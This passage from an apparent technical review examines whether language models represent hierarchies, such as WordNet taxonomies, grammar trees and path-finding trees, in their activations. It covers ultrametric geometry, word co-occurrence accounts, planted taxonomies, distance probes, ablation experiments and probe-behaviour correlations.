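| 20,000 | 0% | 98% | 74% | 22% |

In 20,000 dimensions, nearly all triangles are ultrametric in both sets. Murtagh concludes that very high-dimensional data have a simple, hierarchical structure. In the single cloud, though, every ultrametric triangle is equilateral, so the hierarchy is only a star.

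The isosceles triangles are the informative ones because they show that some points are closer together than others. In 20,000 dimensions, they appear only when the data has clusters, and about as often as simple counting predicts. Three points chosen at random from two equal clusters all come from the same cluster about 25% of the time, which gives an equilateral triangle. The other 75% of the time, two come from one cluster and one from the other, which gives an isosceles triangle. The observed shares were close to this, at 22% equilateral and 74% isosceles. High dimension reduced the noise in the distances, which made it easy to see the two clusters already in the data.

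A researcher who reports only the total share of ultrametric triangles would miss this difference. At 2,000 dimensions, the total is higher for the structureless cloud (80%) than for the two clusters (62%).

Random points can also form a hierarchy with many levels. Zubarev (2013), in *On stochastic generation of ultrametrics in high-dimensional Euclidean spaces*, gives a procedure for producing any hierarchy one likes:

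1. Draw a few random points around the origin, with variance σ₁² in every coordinate.
2. Around each of these, draw new points with variance σ₂².
3. Continue in the same way for as many levels as the hierarchy has, with as many new points around each old one as it has branches. Keep only the last generation.

Zubarev proves that, after division by the square root of the dimension, the distances among the final points converge to an ultrametric as the dimension grows. If two points' lines of descent separate at level j of N, the distance between them approaches

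√( 2(σⱼ² + … + σ_N²) ).

In a test with 10,000 dimensions, two levels and both variances equal to 1, Zubarev sampled three groups of three points. The formula predicts distances of 1.414 within a group and 2 between groups, and the measured distances were 1.402 to 1.420 and 1.959 to 2.028, respectively. In another test, with three levels and 27 points, about 15 dimensions were enough to produce distances that Zubarev considers satisfactorily ultrametric.

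The variances determine how far apart the levels are, but whoever draws the points supplies the tree by choosing which points to draw around which. This is essentially the random branch embedding. If raw activations form an ultrametric with several levels, high dimension can explain why the distances are so regular, but not why particular words are grouped together.

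## If a tree passes the controls, has the network learned a hierarchy?

If a language model's vectors match WordNet better than they match any shuffled taxonomy, even on branches that no probe was trained on, then the tree is present in the geometry. People who say that a network "learned a hierarchy" usually mean more than this. They may mean that training produced machinery specifically for "is a kind of" relations, or that the network relies on the tree to predict the next word.

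Finding a tree in the activations doesn't show where it came from or whether the network uses it. Owl and eagle could be neighbours only because both words often appear near "nest" and "feathers", and the distance between them might not affect what the network writes about owls. Researchers have to study the training text to find out where the tree came from, and interfere with the activations to find out whether the network uses it.

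### A taxonomy made of word counts

Nava and Wyart offer a simple account of the origin in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. "Tree" and "plant", for example, occur together more often than "tree" and "organism". For two words i and j, they measure this tendency by

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

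where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so if they were unrelated. M is 0 for unrelated words and can't exceed 2. In Wikipedia, its average falls roughly exponentially with the tree distance t:

f(t) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235t).

This gives 0.57 for words one edge apart, 0.17 for two edges and 0.01 for four.

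Word2vec, an older method, connects M to geometry. It gives each word a single vector by training on which words occur near each other, and earlier work had shown that the inner product of two of these vectors approximates M. So if M depends only on tree distance, the vectors must encode the tree, even though word2vec was not trained on a taxonomy.

### How the counts split a tree

Nava and Wyart prove that for a complete binary tree, if f is positive and always decreasing, the vectors' main directions of variation separate the large branches first and then the smaller ones inside them.

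The animal tree shows how this works. Write M as a table with one row and one column per word, and fill it in with f. The main directions are the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of weights, one per word, that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and a larger eigenvalue means that the vectors vary more in that direction. With the fitted f, the four largest are:

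| What the direction does | Eigenvalue | animal | bird | fish | owl | eagle | shark | salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same sign for all, larger for general words | 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| separates birds from fish | 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| separates owl from eagle | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| separates shark from salmon | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

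The owl–eagle direction gives owl and eagle opposite weights. Every other word in the table is equally far from both, so the weights cancel for those words. For owl, the result is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 times its weight. The same cancellation works between any two sibling branches, because swapping them leaves all the tree distances unchanged.

The broad split has a larger eigenvalue because it involves more words. If we put weights only on bird and fish, with opposite signs, we get 1.80 again. Extending the weights to owl, eagle, shark and salmon brings in the positive values of M between each category and its own members, which raises the total to 2.71. Similarly, in the general proof, the calculation for a small branch is contained in the calculation for a larger one, and adding words can't lower the largest eigenvalue.

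The theorem extends to trees with more children per node, as long as all nodes on a level have the same number. WordNet isn't that regular, so the result is only approximate for real taxonomies.

The predicted distances increase with distance in the tree, but not in proportion to it. The squared distance between two words t edges apart is 2(f(0) − f(t)), or 2.79, 3.60, 3.84 and 3.91 for one to four edges. Rank correlation with the tree would be perfect, but the distortion of the unsquared distances would be about 3.4. The squared distances for three and four edges differ by less than 2%, so a little noise in the counts could hide the difference.

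### Testing the prediction without a probe

For the test, Nava and Wyart sampled binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 under each of 21 root concepts. They used two sets of vectors with 2,048 coordinates. One was Gemma 2B's whitened unembeddings, and the other was a word2vec-style set that they calculated directly from the Wikipedia counts instead of training it.

For each tree they compared the k main directions of the real vectors, U, with the k main directions that f predicts, V:

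overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and averages k/15 for random directions. With k = 4, chance would therefore give 0.27.

Both sets of vectors scored well above k/15. They also scored higher than two shuffled controls, one that reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary and one that only rearranged the 15 vectors within each tree. The second control is stricter because it keeps any large component that all 15 vectors share. Such a component would match the predicted direction in which every word has the same sign, but it can't explain why the real trees scored higher than the rearranged ones.

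This result didn't use a trained probe, so a probe's capacity can't explain it. A distance probe on 2,048 coordinates has about 2.1 million free parameters and could fit any tree of 15 words exactly. The prediction has two, 1.967 and 1.235, and the first only rescales all the eigenvalues together, so it doesn't affect the overlap. Nava and Wyart fitted both to Wikipedia counts and never adjusted them to Gemma's vectors. A different decay formula, a power law, also beat the controls.

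It is harder to judge how broadly the result holds. Only 21 roots had enough suitable descendants, and trees under the same root share words, so the 5,000 trees provide far fewer than 5,000 independent tests. With seven-word trees there were 144 roots, and most still beat the stricter control. The match was also much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, where the network does much of its computing.

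The result is good evidence that the tree is present in Gemma's unembeddings. But the vectors calculated from Wikipedia show the same pattern, and they come from a table of word counts, which has no machinery for "is a kind of". So the pattern can't be evidence that Gemma has such machinery. The right angles that Park and colleagues reported between parent and child concepts can't be evidence of it either, because Nava and Wyart also found them in vectors built from f alone.

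They go further and conclude that this organisation may be useful to a network but doesn't arise because it is useful. The experiment supports the weaker claim that word counts are enough to produce the pattern. Nobody changed the counts and retrained Gemma, so the pattern in that model could have another cause.

### Planting a taxonomy in the training text

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, did change the training text. They invented eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a binary tree three levels deep, with creatures on the same branch sharing more properties. The text stated only which creature had which property and never described the tree. The researchers continued training existing language models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families on data in which these sentences made up about 2–4% of the tokens.

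They then grouped the creatures by the similarity of their activations, without training a probe. In a version of OLMo 2 with a billion parameters, the grouping matched the planted tree perfectly. Eight items can form a balanced binary tree in 315 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck. The same procedure didn't recover the tree before the new training. The tree's origin is clear in this case, because it existed only in the pattern of shared properties.

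The models' behaviour changed too. During training, the researchers stated one extra property for a creature but never for its closest sibling. The models gave that property a higher probability for the sibling than they gave to properties stated only for creatures on other branches. When the researchers left out the shared properties, this difference disappeared.

A tree that arises from simple statistics may still matter to what the network does. The models learned a taxonomy from sentences about individual creatures and inferred new facts along its branches. This effect was weaker in larger models given the same data, perhaps because they could memorise each fact separately, and it faded once the models stopped seeing those sentences. The geometry and the inferences appeared together, but that alone doesn't show that the inferences depended on the geometry.

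For grammar trees, one simple statistic to control for is the distance between words in the sentence. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that probes are more likely to link two words the closer together they are, and that probes represent deeply nested structures poorly. The probes still recover grammatical links far more accurately than a linear baseline or the raw activations, so closeness explains only part of the result.

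### Reading and removing trees in a reasoning task

To find out whether a network uses a tree, researchers can remove the relevant directions from its activations, which is called ablation, and check whether its answers get worse. *H-Probes* combines ablation with trained probes in a task where the model has to work with a tree explicitly.

The prompt shows a small binary tree with numbered nodes, and the model must give the shortest path from one node to another, or through three nodes in order. The researchers tested three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, and three chat models. The largest reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, got 88.5% of the paths exactly right, compared with 17.9% for the largest chat model.

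They reduced the activations of the nodes in the final answer to ten principal components and trained distance probes of rank 2 to 5 on half the problems. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average squared error on the other half was about 0.40 or 0.41 at every rank, well below the error of a baseline with shuffled nodes.

Limiting the probe to rank 5 does little to prevent overfitting, because the largest trees had only seven nodes, and an exact squared-distance copy of seven nodes needs just six dimensions. The protection comes from testing on new problems and from renumbering the nodes at random for every problem, so that the probe can't memorise their places.

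Renumbering doesn't remove a simpler shortcut, which is to use each node's position in the answer. Any section of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, so in a problem with one start and one destination, the tree distance between two nodes in a correct answer is how many places apart they are. A probe that read only position would be exactly right on these problems, which make up half the data. The shuffled baseline can't detect this, because shuffling the nodes also breaks the link with position.

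This shortcut could also explain two results that look like evidence of a real tree. Probes trained on trees of depth 1 and 2 still tracked distance well in trees of depth 3 and 4, but their estimates of a node's depth correlated only weakly with its true depth (about 0.2 to 0.3). Position predicts distance along a path in a tree of any size, but it is a much weaker guide to depth. The probes were also more accurate when the model had answered correctly, which could be because the number of positions between two nodes in a wrong path needn't match their distance in the tree. However, some plots show repeated visits to the same node close together, which position alone wouldn't produce, though the researchers chose several of those examples for their quality.

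For the ablation, they removed six directions at one layer, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe, and had the model answer again. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six main components of the model's activations during its reasoning, and less than when they removed the six main components of the node activations. The model's accuracy therefore depended on something in the probes' directions. But those directions all lie within the ten components where the activations vary most, and removing other high-variance directions did similar damage, so the comparison doesn't show that the tree in particular matters.

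### Mathematics problems and HiBench

The team repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. A language model judged which steps of each written solution depended on which earlier steps, and the probe learned distances in the resulting graph. These are the effects of the ablations on problems that each 14-billion-parameter model had originally solved:

| | Reasoning model | Chat model |
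|---|---|---|
| Problems solved before ablation | 364 | 305 |
| Best correlation of the distance probe | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy lost, random directions | 2.75 points (10 problems) | 6.23 points (19) |
| Accuracy lost, distance directions | 5.49 points (20) | 33.77 points (103) |
| Accuracy lost, distance and depth directions | 4.40 points (16) | 39.02 points (119) |

For the reasoning model, the evidence is ten extra wrong answers. Removing both the depth direction and the distance directions led to four fewer wrong answers than removing the distance directions alone, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

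The chat model's loss of 103 problems against 19 is much too large to be chance. But its distance probe was slightly less accurate than the reasoning model's, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much damage removing its directions does. The researchers attribute the larger loss to the model being more fragile, not to it representing hierarchy better. Random directions are also a weak comparison here, since they usually carry far less of the activations' variance than directions chosen from the top ten components.

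The results were mixed on HiBench, a collection of tasks about hierarchies. One task asks for the common ancestor of two nodes. Of the 33 questions the reasoning model had answered correctly, it still got 17 right after the probe's directions were removed, compared with 24 after random directions were removed. But removing the probe's directions also corrected 16 wrong answers, so overall accuracy didn't change.

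### What else an ablation removes

Directions that carry a tree usually carry other information too, so removing them removes that information as well. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show that this can make the results misleading. They removed information about grammatical relations from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. Accuracy fell from 94% to 9% with a common method that removes hundreds of directions, but it fell to 5% when they removed the same number of random directions. The first drop therefore doesn't show that BERT relies on grammar.

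Two more precise methods, which removed only 41 directions, gave clearer results. Accuracy fell to 79% with one and 87% with the other, while random removal left it at about 94%. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues put the correct grammatical labels back into the altered activations, accuracy recovered almost completely with the precise methods and less fully with the cruder one, so the cruder method had also destroyed other information.

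In another experiment by members of the *H-Probes* team, removing a decodable tree had no effect. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny networks on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). The network must close the most recently opened bracket first. Probes could decode both depth and distance in the nesting, though the distance probe's correlation was only 0.35.

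Removing the two directions most important to the distance probe did not reduce accuracy on brackets far from their partners, while removing two random directions reduced it by 20 percentage points. The network depended much more on attention, the operation by which it draws information from earlier tokens. When Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from each closing bracket to the bracket it had to match, accuracy fell by 97 points in the harder versions of the task, whereas blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point.

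The tree seems to be present but unused, except perhaps in attention. Attention works by comparing two vectors calculated from the activations, a "query" and a "key". In a follow-up, the researchers removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, and attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 points or more. The network may therefore use this geometry to find the right bracket, even though it can do without the same directions elsewhere.

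A network can also use information that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the models' answers, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

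### Do better grammar trees go with better grammar?

If networks use the trees that probes find, we might expect networks with more accurate trees to perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this for grammar in 32 language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of grammar probe, including Hewitt and Manning's, and scored them by the share of tree edges they recovered. They compared these scores with each model's performance on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

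None of the probes significantly predicted overall performance. For Hewitt and Manning's probe, the correlation across the 32 models was about 0.28, with a p-value of 0.12. Only one of the 13 types of grammatical rule showed a significant link, the agreement of words like "himself" with the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading much into this link, because a control probe trained on word meanings instead of grammar significantly predicted performance on a different rule, irregular word forms.

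In four difficult sets, they also checked for each sentence whether the probe had found the edge that mattered most, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In three of these sets, most models had mismatches on about 40–60% of sentences, where the probe found the edge but the model failed the pair, or the probe missed the edge but the model passed. If finding the edge were unrelated to passing the pair, we would expect a model that passes half the pairs to have mismatches on 50% of sentences.

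The study is strong evidence against using a probe's score to measure how well a model handles grammar, but weaker evidence that models don't use grammar trees. With only 32 models, the overall result fits anything from no relationship to about 0.3 extra points on BLiMP for each extra point on the probe. And if every model relied on its tree but failed for other reasons, the scores wouldn't correlate, even though every model would do worse without its tree.

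Interventions on the same kinds of sentence support this caution. Probe scores didn't predict how well models handle questions such as "What did she eat?", where "what" belongs after "eat". Yet *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) traced the processing of such sentences to particular places inside three Pythia models, all of which are among the 32. It did so by training interventions that make a model expect a missing word where there is none. (A trained intervention can overfit, as a probe can, so this method needs controls too.)

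In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) take the 32-model result to mean that probes and behavioural tests recover different aspects of grammar. In their own experiment, swapping the activation of a sentence's main verb changed the probe distances between other words. They treat this as evidence that the representation is causally active, but leave open whether the model's behaviour relies on it.

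The ablations are a more direct test of whether a network uses a tree than a comparison between models, because they show how changing one network affects its answers. But the ablations that removed tree distances involved mathematics, artificial trees and brackets. The ablation of English grammar in BERT removed the labels of grammatical relations instead of tree distances, and it measured word prediction instead of the choice between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. So the ablations and the 32-model result can't refute each other. On present evidence, removing a probe's directions sometimes harms a network's performance, but it's seldom clear that losing the tree is the cause.

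For taxonomies, the closest evidence comes from adding directions instead of removing them. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) learned linear maps between the activations of things and their categories, such as cities and countries. They tested the maps on branches left out of training, such as Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked the right category for 68% of places and 72% of organisms, counting only items the model could already classify.

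They then edited the activations. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they would subtract the vector for being part of France and add the one for being part of Germany. The edit made the new category more probable than the original for 67% of places and 57% of organisms, compared with 42% and 18% when they used averages of each category's members. So these vectors influence what the model writes. But each edit tests only a single step from a thing to its category. A model could take that step using a separate list of members for each category, without using the distances between branches.
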